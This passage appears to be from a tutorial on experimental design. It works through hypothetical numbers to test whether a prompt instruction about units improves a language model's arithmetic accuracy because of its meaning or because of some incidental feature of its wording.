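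Paraphrases may also split into two groups, some near 73% and others near 61%, which an average would hide. The experimenter should look for what the successful paraphrases share, such as the word "unit" or a position at the start of the prompt, and test that feature separately.

Testing a second model can help interpret either result. Suppose its accuracy is 55% without the instruction. If the original instruction raises that to 68%, the gain is 13 points, compared with 15 for the first model. This is consistent with an effect based on meaning, but also with an association that both models share. If accuracy rises only to 56%, the effect may be specific to the first model, unless the second model already writes down units without being told.

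The most informative test here may be to predict where the gain should occur. Suppose 300 of the problems mix units, such as minutes and hours, and the model originally solves 40% of these. If the advice works because of its meaning, most of the improvement should be on these problems. If all 150 extra correct answers came from them, accuracy there would rise to 90%, with no change on the other 700. That would be strong evidence that the instruction's meaning caused the gain, especially if the experimenter had made the prediction in advance.

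If the 150 extra answers are instead spread evenly over all the problems, the advice about units doesn't explain them. The instruction might still work through its meaning, by making the model write out more of its reasoning. To test this, the experimenter could replace the advice about units with a request to write out every step. If accuracy stays near 75%, this explanation is probably right. If accuracy falls to 60% and paraphrases of the original instruction also fail, a hidden signal in the wording is the more likely explanation.
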